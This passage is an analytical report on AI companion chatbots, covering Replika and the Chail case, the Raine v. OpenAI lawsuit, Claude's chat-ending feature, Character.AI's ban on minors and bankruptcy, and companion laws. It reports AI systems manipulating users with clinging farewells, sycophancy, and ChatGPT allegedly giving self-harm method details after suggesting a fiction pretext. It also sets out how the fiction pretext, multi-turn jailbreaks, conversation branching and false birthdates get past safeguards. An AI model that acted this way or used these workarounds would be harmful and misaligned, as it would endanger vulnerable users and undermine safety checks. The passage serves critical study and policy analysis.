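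The court heard about these exchanges as part of the evidence on Chail's plans and state of mind. He had tried to find work that would bring him close to the royal family before he created the companion, and the judge concluded that his homicidal thoughts came before his psychosis. The court did not find that Sarai had given him the idea. The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a psychiatric hospital. Luka was not a party to the case, and the court did not decide whether the company bore any responsibility.

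### Can a companion be the target of manipulation?

Chail's messages to Sarai were sincere, but other users deceive their companions. It is unclear whether this deception counts as manipulation if Replika has no interests.

The best argument that users' treatment of Replika doesn't count as manipulation rests on a comparison with simpler machines. Someone who holds a match to a thermostat to turn off the heating has operated it in an unusual way, but hasn't manipulated it in any morally important sense. Manipulation is objectionable because it bypasses a person's judgement and makes her serve someone else's ends. A program with no ends of its own loses nothing, so calling it a victim treats its persona as real.

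Unlike a thermostat, a language model can respond to reasons, at least in how it behaves. A user can tell a companion truthfully what she wants, or she can invent a situation and rely on the model to respond as if it were real, as players did with Lie Buxi. Inventing a situation is manipulation by the definition used here, because it exploits a weakness instead of giving a good reason. Users can therefore manipulate a system without interests, even though they cannot wrong it. Any wrong is done to people, such as other users whose companions learn from dishonest ratings.

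### Can a companion manipulate without intending to?

Manipulation usually involves a plan. Namvarpour and colleagues similarly distinguish human harassers, who mean to intimidate or offend, from Replika, whose behaviour came from flawed data and design. A storm can also keep a guest from going home without manipulating her. On this view, a companion that begs a user to stay is only producing a likely continuation of the text, and only the people who built it could be manipulating the user.

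A cuckoo chick is a better comparison than the storm, which doesn't work on the guest's feelings of obligation. The chick's begging calls get birds of another species to feed it. It doesn't need a plan, because the call evolved because it exploits those birds' instincts. A company that selects replies for the attention they attract can produce messages that exploit human weaknesses in the same way.

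Chai's engineers have described one way to make such a selection. According to a post by Chai Research, the system writes several replies to each message, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Suppose that one candidate reply in ten to a farewell is a plea to stay, and that the reward model always prefers pleas. With $n$ independent candidates, the user sees a plea with probability

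$$1 - 0.9^{n}$$

which is 34% for four candidates and 57% for eight. Nobody has to write a plea or even notice that the scores favour them.

These numbers are invented, and the real pattern is less simple. In the audit, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps that used them. Its engineers mainly measured success by whether a new user was still sending messages 30 days later. If these farewells put people off in the long run, as De Freitas and his co-authors found, a company that selects replies for 30-day retention may end up with fewer such farewells than one that selects for keeping users in the chat another minute. Nobody outside the other companies knows which replies they selected for. Their companions may have learned clinging farewells from human writing, without any selection for attention.

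The definition covers a clinging farewell, intended or not, if it works by exploiting a weakness. The farewell experiment suggests that some do, since people stayed out of curiosity, anger or politeness after they had decided to go. Intention affects blame. Luka's managers can form intentions even if Replika can't, and a company that keeps the feature after learning of its effect does so by choice.

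A companion and its user can manipulate each other. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a jealous Character.AI companion that objected to her boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend". The companion accepted the false description and became slightly friendlier. But when she travelled to see her boyfriend, it still sent messages to her phone asking why she was with somebody else.

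## Raine v. OpenAI: who is responsible when a vulnerable user gets round the safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT and got round its safeguards. The central question in *Raine v. OpenAI* is whether a chatbot's maker is responsible for its replies. The court in the Chail case did not have to decide that question, and it was still open in December 2026.

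### What the family alleges

The fullest public account is the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, who would have to prove its allegations at trial. They say Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, was confiding in it about anxiety and grief by late autumn, and told it in December that he thought about suicide. By March 2025 he was spending almost four hours a day on it. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, continued the conversation after he described several attempts, and advised him against confiding in his mother. They acknowledge it sometimes suggested getting help, but say it then continued as before.

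The lawyers argue that OpenAI designed features of ChatGPT to deepen users' reliance on it, and that Adam came to depend on it in place of his family. They point to its memory, which was on by default and saved personal details, and to its replies, which expressed empathy, praised him and offered to keep talking. As evidence of sycophancy, they quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive. But OpenAI was explaining an update that it began releasing on 24 April 2025, almost two weeks after Adam died, so the admission is weak evidence about the version he used. Earlier versions may still have had a milder form of the same fault.

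The family also objects to changes in OpenAI's rules for its models. The family's lawyers say the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content until May 2024. Just before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told ChatGPT to let people who mentioned suicide feel heard and not to change the subject or leave the conversation, but still not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, the company removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The lawyers call these instructions contradictory and say OpenAI made the changes to keep people talking.

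A more charitable reading is that a model could in principle do what crisis-line volunteers do, which is to stay in the conversation while withholding information about methods. A flat refusal might drive away someone who needs to talk. The lawyers also point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, after the February change, but he was becoming more unwell over the same months, which could explain much of the increase.

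OpenAI's software scored messages for signs of self-harm throughout. By the lawyers' count, it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. But the last picture Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0%. Software that scores each item separately can miss a danger that is obvious from the pattern. The lawyers say OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations but never stopped one of Adam's, even though ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

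### Requests presented as fiction

The lawyers describe an occasion when Adam asked about methods and ChatGPT volunteered that it could help if the question was for a piece of writing, or listen if he was asking for personal reasons. When he asked something more specific, it first gave him crisis resources instead of answering, but it answered after he said he was creating a character. The family argues that ChatGPT itself had suggested the way round its limits.

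If that account is accurate, Adam did not need any skill to find the workaround, because ChatGPT told him which purpose would get him past the safeguard. It presumably did this because many people do ask about suicide for stories, and a helpful assistant tries to find out what the user wants. But once ChatGPT had named the acceptable purpose, Adam's saying that it was his purpose was very weak evidence that it was.

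Many of the alleged answers involved no fiction. The family's lawyers say that in the final conversation ChatGPT wrote that it understood Adam's purpose and still gave him practical information.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said Adam's chat history showed that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that OpenAI also said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken terms forbidding its use for suicide or self-harm. The terms also prohibit bypassing safety measures. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports this argument and the reply of Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, that OpenAI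 was trying to shift the blame onto the teenager.

The 100 warnings are consistent with the family's account, since the family's lawyers also describe replies that combined crisis resources with harmful detail. The two sides disagree about how much a warning should count when the same product then provides what it warned about.

Outsiders can't easily judge the whole exchange. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

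### The misuse argument, step by step

OpenAI's filing attributes the harm, "in whole or in part", to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", in words that Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* repeats from NBC News. Written out in full, the argument seems to be this:

1. OpenAI's terms forbade people to use ChatGPT for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards.
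2. Adam did both.
3. OpenAI did not intend this use and could not have foreseen it.
4. The forbidden use, and not a fault in ChatGPT, caused his death.
5. A company is not responsible for harm caused by a use that it neither allowed nor could have foreseen.

OpenAI's terms did contain these bans, but the bans are also evidence that the company expected some people to break them. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about suicide, built software to detect them and taught ChatGPT to suggest crisis lines. The claim that it could not have foreseen such use is therefore the weakest part of its argument. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse excuses a manufacturer completely only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. It is reasonably foreseeable that a teenager would confide suicidal thoughts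 to a chatbot and then claim to be writing a story.

Adam may have bypassed the safeguards in some conversations and not others. If ChatGPT answered him when he was open about his purpose, he had no safeguard to bypass. OpenAI could reply that he still broke the ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm. But that turns the ban into a rule against mentioning a crisis in the wrong way, and few people in crisis would be thinking about the terms of use.

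Causation is harder for the family to prove, because the transcripts can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. OpenAI will point to his earlier risk factors and the warnings. But the risk factors could also help the family, because suicide safeguards exist for people already at risk, and a product can make an existing danger worse. A jury could also divide the responsibility. California law reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault, so a $10 million award would fall to $7 million if the jury assigned Adam 30% of the fault. The words "in part" allow OpenAI to ask for such a reduction even if its complete defence fails.

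### Does "adversarial" fit?

Adam was an adversarial user, by the definition used here, when he disguised a personal question as fiction to get an answer that ChatGPT had withheld. But "adversarial" is misleading in his case, because it suggests somebody from whom others need protection, such as a user who wants help breaking into a bank's computers. Withholding information about self-harm protects the user who asks for it.

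The manufacturer of a flimsy stair gate can't defend it by saying that the toddler who climbed over had no permission to, since families buy gates to stop toddlers who try. Unlike a toddler, Adam was 16 and could understand a warning and invent a cover story. No company can promise that its safeguards will stop every determined person, and it would be unfair to hold OpenAI responsible merely because someone got past them. But a safeguard should withstand ordinary attempts to get round it, including one of the most common, which is to say that the question is for a story.

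Novelists say the same thing truthfully, so OpenAI can't simply treat every mention of fiction as a lie. Suppose that $p$ is the probability that the person asking is at risk, $H$ is the harm of answering such a person, and $c$ is the cost of refusing a genuine novelist. Withholding the information is better when

$$pH > (1-p)\,c$$

If $H$ is 10,000 times as large as $c$, this holds whenever $p$ is more than about one in 10,000. The ratio is invented, but refusing a novelist does little harm, because a scene about suicide rarely needs technical detail. After months of flagged messages, $p$ would be far above the threshold, even if the user said the questions were about a character.

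Signs of distress earlier in a conversation should therefore make a model less likely to answer a dangerous request, but friendliness should not make it more likely to do so.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. Edelson PC quotes OpenAI's statement that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI did not explain the cause. Two possibilities are that the model follows its instructions less closely as a conversation grows, and that it drifts from its assistant persona. Researchers have measured both effects in other models.

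The family's lawyers treat the post as proof that OpenAI concealed a known defect. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time", which shows that it knew by August but not whether it knew in April. Internal documents could settle this if the case reaches discovery.

The lawyers also compare GPT-4o's scores on two kinds of test in OpenAI's report on GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-message tests, but only 73.5% of the time in tests with several turns. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated questions before releasing it for long conversations. The multi-turn tests may have contained harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a perfect score on single questions was a poor guide to how the model would behave with someone like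 Adam.

### What OpenAI has changed

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents about a teenager's use. OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, and that it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* lists other changes: more links to crisis lines, reminders to take a break, software that predicts which accounts belong to minors, and a system that passes sensitive conversations to models with stricter safeguards. ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, followed in August 2026.

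Routing addresses the problem of long conversations most directly, provided that the software detects the danger. It would have done nothing about a message that scored 0% unless it also took earlier messages into account. The stricter model presumably still receives the earlier conversation, which contains signs of distress but also a long record of compliant replies.

Age prediction would probably have added little in Adam's case. His family says ChatGPT's memory already recorded that he was 16, so the failure they describe is that ChatGPT didn't act on it. Age prediction should help more with teenagers who never mention their age.

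Alerting other people that a user may be in danger risks false alarms. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so wrongly flagging one user in 10,000 each week would produce more than 90,000 false alerts, some of which would tell parents about private conversations that posed no danger. A less sensitive system would send fewer false alerts but miss more people in real danger. Parents also receive alerts only if they have set up the parental controls.

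OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts in late 2025 and reported fewer inappropriate replies afterwards, but it made those measurements itself. Independent tests of GPT 5.1 by Jain and colleagues gave mildly encouraging results, but they covered personal advice, not conversations with people in crisis.

A lawsuit over a later death raises doubts about whether the changes are enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that he started by asking about Stoic philosophy, that ChatGPT gradually steered him towards nihilism even though it had his age, and that it alerted nobody when he raised the subject of ending his life 23 days before he died. In this account he used no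 fictional framing or other trick, so OpenAI could not easily argue that he got round a safeguard.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

Megan Garcia brought a similar case before the Raines did. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead in May 2025.

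Character Technologies had argued that its chatbots' replies were speech, and that the First Amendment therefore protected the company from liability for them. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the replies were speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

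Conway was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so she assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true and asked whether they would support a legal claim. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the boy's death. The company had already closed open-ended chat to minors when it and Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling may persuade other judges, but it doesn't bind the California courts.

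Her distinction between design and expression would help with parts of the Raine case. Memory, age checks and the failure to stop a conversation look like design. The answers look more like expression, though the family can argue that a bad answer shows a defective safeguard. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, says courts increasingly ask whether particular features resemble things that product law already covers, including safeguards and foreseeable misuse. Under that approach, a court could examine how ChatGPT handled claims that a request was for fiction without first deciding whether all software is a product.

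### Where the lawsuits stand

By late 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits and several from governments. News reports sometimes present complaints as findings, so the table lists the two separately.

| Date | Event | Type | What it settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Conway allows most of Garcia's claims | Ruling before trial | The claims could proceed |
| January 2026 | Garcia and Character Technologies agree to settle | Settlement | That dispute, with no finding of fault |
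| February 2026 | A California judge groups 12 ChatGPT cases together | Procedural ruling | How the courts will manage the cases |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Complaint | Nothing yet |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Complaints | Nothing yet |
| October and November 2026 | OpenAI asks a federal court to dismiss suits over a shooting | Requests by the defendant | Nothing until the judge rules |

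The February ruling covered 12 cases, including Raine. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused the cases until a new judge took them over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Grouping saves the courts from deciding the same legal questions 12 times, but it can delay the family that sued first. More cases followed, including three that the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, one of them brought by the Habibs. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, from late 2026, reports that the families still do not know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

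OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University sued the company over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). If the court agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, OpenAI will be able to cite that decision in the Raines' California case, where the main claims depend on product law.

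The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) made Florida the first state to sue OpenAI. Texas and the Canadian province of British Columbia have also sued. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that this group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who joined litigation against Meta in 2023. OpenAI responded that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

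The eight states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. They want changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, as well as penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young people who came to harm, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want a limit on developing models that can improve themselves, which has little to do with emotional reliance.

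The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The misuse defence is less useful against that claim. If Adam breached the terms, that might reduce what OpenAI owes his parents, but it would not make a misleading statement about safety true.

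## Claude and Character.AI: ending or closing the conversation

The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI could have stopped Adam's conversations but never did. In the second half of 2025, two other companies introduced safeguards that do stop conversations. Anthropic let some Claude models end a chat with a persistently abusive user, and Character.AI closed open-ended chat to everyone under 18. Claude's safeguard acts only after the abuse has begun, while Character.AI's is based on age and applies before a teenager has typed anything.

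### When Claude can end a chat

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes the feature, which covered those two models in its consumer chat apps when it launched that August. The scope may have changed since then, because Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment and has released newer models.

Claude may end a chat if the user asks it to. Otherwise, it may do so only as a last resort, when someone has persisted with abuse or harmful requests, several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature, even when discussing very controversial subjects. When a reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude kept chatting. One attempt is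 weak evidence, but the result is consistent with a feature meant for extreme cases.

Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. An abusive user could pretend to be in danger to keep the chat open, but would gain little, because Claude could still refuse his requests. A worse mistake would be to miss real danger, as OpenAI's software seems to have done with Adam's last picture.

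Once Claude has ended a chat, the user can't add new messages to it. They can still use their other chats and start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended chat and continue from there on a new branch. Anthropic allowed this so that people wouldn't lose long conversations that mattered to them.

### How much an adversarial user loses

Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* speculated that the feature could be the beginning of the end for jailbreakers. The feature could plausibly make some jailbreaks harder, because they work by building up agreement over many messages, and a user who has to start a new chat loses that context. Anthropic didn't make this argument, and said only that the feature had "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards".

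Suppose that a jailbreak takes 20 messages of preparation, after which each attempt at the forbidden request has a one in ten chance of working. The user will need ten attempts on average, so 30 messages in all if the chat never ends. If Claude ended the chat after every failed attempt, the user would have to repeat the preparation each time, and the average would rise to 210 messages. If Claude waited for five failures, which is closer to Anthropic's rule, the average would be

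$$\frac{20}{1 - 0.9^{5}} + 10 \approx 59$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the feature's effect depends on whether the user loses the context. A user who can go back and edit the 21st message keeps all the preparation, so the average falls to 30 again. The feature as announced is therefore a weak defence against a patient jailbreaker. Anthropic could strengthen it by removing the option to branch, but then anyone Claude cut off by mistake would lose their conversation.

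Losing the context can also help the user, because the context includes Claude's refusals. Jordan found that after refusing a larger request, Gemini 3.1 Pro was less compliant and Claude Opus 5 was more compliant. A fresh start would therefore help someone trying to persuade Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Claude Opus 5.

### Does it matter if someone abuses a simulated person?

Anthropic built the feature mainly in case Claude's own welfare matters. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, such as requests for sexual content involving minors. It also showed what Anthropic called apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and in simulated conversations it tended to leave when it could. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. It argues that the precaution is worth taking even if the chance of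 preventing harm is small, because ending a few extreme chats has little downside.

These tests are weak evidence of suffering because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained that way might well choose to leave whether or not it felt anything. But the precaution doesn't require strong evidence as long as its burden is small, and the option to branch helps limit the burden on users.

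Abuse might matter even if the system feels nothing. Ackles and Whitson argue in *Blind Compliance* (2026) that, whatever the machine experiences, a user who controls a simulated partner re-enacts coercive control, the pattern of domination found in abusive relationships.

A sceptic can reply that re-enacting a wrong isn't always wrong. An actor who plays a violent husband every night doesn't coerce anybody. Coercive control is terrible because it takes away a person's freedom, and a companion that has no experiences has no freedom to lose. On this view, the resemblance matters only if the habit harms the user or other people.

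Abusing a companion could lead users to treat people worse, since the companion may reward cruelty with more affection, whereas an actor's colleagues would object if he kept playing a cruel role after the curtain fell. But some users might take out their anger on a companion and treat people better as a result. Determining which happens requires evidence about how users behave afterwards, and there is little research on people who abuse companions, as was the case for Replika.

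How a companion should respond to abuse depends on why the abuse is a concern. If the system might suffer, it should be able to end the conversation even when doing so teaches the user nothing. If the concern is the user's habits, ending the conversation helps only if the user takes it as a limit, and a companion that forgives everything a minute later might do more harm than one that never objects.

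A companion that can leave can also use that ability to pressure its user, as the AI boyfriend on BIMOBIMO did when it blocked a woman after arguments. When Claude ends a conversation, the user doesn't have to appease it, because they can start a new chat immediately. A companion company that copied the feature would need to keep it separate from the character's moods and from anything the company sells.

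### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. According to Fortune (2025), the company attributed the decision at least partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter. It was also defending several lawsuits, including one by Megan Garcia, most of which a judge had allowed to proceed.

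Character.AI had already tried giving teenagers a separate model with its own filters and restricting their ability to edit replies. Closing the chats, unlike those measures, doesn't depend on catching each bad exchange, but it also takes them away from teenagers who were using them harmlessly. Jones describes their disappointment in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. The phase-out gave them some time to adjust, but less than four weeks.

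In place of chat, Character.AI offered ways to make videos, stories and streams with its characters. Minors could still create characters and reread their old chats, which is why JD Supra's *Social Links* called the change a "partial ban". One of the new features, Stories, lets a user set up a scenario between AI characters. This gives a teenager less opportunity to build rapport, because the characters talk to each other instead of responding to the teenager's confidences. But the scenes can still contain unsuitable material, so the company needs filters.

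### Age checks and ways around them

Character.AI planned to use identity documents and users' behavior on the platform to tell minors from adults. Garcia objected that this was "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026. The complaint alleges that the restriction applied only to people who reported being under 18, and that children could easily return to open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. If that is right, Character.AI took the word of the person who wanted access, as Grok did. The allegation is not a court finding, and the complaint acknowledges that the company claimed to have introduced age checks.

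The number of accounts registered to minors doesn't measure how many minors evaded the limit. In November 2026, state officials counted more than 2.1 million such accounts among 21 million American accounts. That count would miss every minor who successfully claimed to be an adult. Surveying teenagers, or testing the age checks with new accounts as Common Sense Media did with Grok, would give better evidence.

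It is also unclear how many teenagers moved to other apps. Kentucky's complaint, citing a statistics website, put the platform's monthly users at over 20 million, while reports from October 2026 put them at about 12 million. Teenagers leaving because of the restriction may explain some of the difference, but the two figures may not be comparable, and neither shows where users went.

Where teenagers go after leaving Character.AI matters because other companion apps may be worse. In the audit by De Freitas and his co-authors, PolyBuzz and Talkie used manipulative farewells about twice as often as Character.AI. A teenager who switched to either could face more pressure to keep talking, even though Character.AI's own figures would show an improvement.

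### Kentucky's wider allegations

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes Kentucky's lawsuit as the first by a state over chatbot harm. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation, and exposed minors to sexual and violent content. The state says some characters came from children's programmes such as *Bluey*, while others called themselves therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. It also alleges the replacement feature, Stories, let minors create explicit, romantic and violent scenes.

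The state is also suing the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas behind the farewell audit). Both had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release at the time. According to the complaint, Google cited unresolved safety concerns. Kentucky argues that the founders therefore knew the dangers, and quotes Shazeer as saying in 2023 that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". The quotation is good evidence that he was in a hurry, but much weaker evidence that he foresaw particular harms.

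Kentucky also claims that the app preys on children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. But the Reddit users whom Namvarpour, Chang and Razi studied often knew the difference and felt attached anyway. Reminding a teenager that a character isn't real would therefore not necessarily weaken the attachment.

### Why the company filed for bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells its business. The chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a sworn declaration described in KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, he cited high legal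 costs, difficulty becoming profitable and potential investors' worries about litigation. He also said 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or roughly 70 cents for each of its about 12 million monthly users. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* attributes the losses to the cost of computing power and specialist staff. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its legal costs a contributing cause but described its business as unsustainable even without them.

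None of these reported causes is the restriction on minors, and the restriction didn't necessarily cause the bankruptcy just because it came 11 months earlier. The company may have lost subscribers and advertising revenue by closing the chat, but it may also have saved money on generating replies and avoided some later lawsuits. Someone could equally argue that weak early safeguards led to the lawsuits that frightened investors. That fits Adams's account somewhat better, but the size of the monthly losses suggests that the company would have been in trouble anyway.

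### Who gets the chats

A companion's records are unusually sensitive because people tell it things they tell nobody else. Two days after the filing, 40 state attorneys general notified the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. UA.News' *40 US state AGs demand Character.AI data protections*, relaying The Verge, reports that they demanded effective age verification, limits on minors' interactions with chatbots, crisis measures and a way for users to delete their data. The states also wanted limits on how a buyer could use private conversations and assurance that the buyer would not weaken existing safeguards.

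In late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the terms of the planned sale. The assets included chats about self-harm and eating disorders, users' IP addresses, and Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the states argued the deal would let the buyer ignore the company's privacy policy and refuse requests to delete data.

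The risk scores are a safeguard that can create a new danger. A company needs some record of users' distress to notice a pattern that a single message doesn't reveal, and the Raines' lawyers say OpenAI should have noticed one. But the same record is a list of vulnerable people, which a buyer could use to decide whom to protect or exploit. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to target gameable users with much less information.

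Both sides could cite the company's privacy policy. In it, the company told users that it did not sell personal information for money, but also that it could disclose their data, including chat transcripts, as part of a sale of the business. A user who read only the first statement would reasonably have expected more protection than the policy provided.

On 2 December, the company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave, won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Disney, which a year earlier had ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters, won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The licence doesn't include users'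 chats.

Smirks and Pangs will receive adults' accounts and chat histories so that those users can keep using the service. The company said that no accounts of users under 18, or any associated data, would be transferred. According to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*, the states had asked the court to reject the terms or, at the least, to keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of the sale. Excluding minors' data meets only part of that request, because the sale still includes adults' private chats.

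The exclusion may still miss some children's conversations. If the company relies on the ages users gave, a teenager who entered a false birthdate to keep chatting will have their records sold with the adults'. The company also infers users' ages, which could identify some of these accounts, but it did not say which ages it would use. It also did not explain what would happen to chats that someone wrote at 16 if they are now 18.

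Both sales still needed the court's approval when the company announced them, and the judge was due to consider them on 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete them around the end of the month. It said Smirks and Pangs was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, but listed no specific obligations in the announcement.

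## California, New York and China: rules for companion products

Character.AI chose most of its own safeguards, so a new owner could weaken many of them. Three governments have now written rules that bind whoever runs a companion product. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). California's first companion law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026 (Tech.co, *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*). China's Interim Measures, which five agencies issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

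### Which products count

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities: it gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The bill exempts bots used only for customer service, internal research or technical help, so a customer service bot that also meets social needs may not qualify. Before the bill passed, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gave the example of a hotel's virtual concierge that is friendly and remembers returning guests. Its main job is booking rooms, but it might also meet a lonely guest's social needs. A general assistant with a memory, such as ChatGPT, probably fits the definition too.

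New York's definition is slightly narrower than California's. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by doing three things: using what they remember about a user to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal affairs. Because a system has to do all three, a New York developer might escape the law by removing a single feature, such as unprompted questions about how the user is feeling. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's SB 243 requires neither memory nor unprompted questions.

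China regulates services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the government's December 2025 draft might cover only companions or almost every chatbot. The final Measures, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in full as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction. It is therefore unclear whether they cover a work assistant that someone confides in every night. Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), also argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures need clearer concepts and should separate the duties of direct and indirect providers.

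### The duties compared

The California column describes SB 243 as it stands until the end of 2026, when an amendment removes its special duties towards minors.

| Subject | California (SB 243) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to AI | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | When an interaction begins, but no more than once a day | Always, with a further notice if the user seems too dependent |
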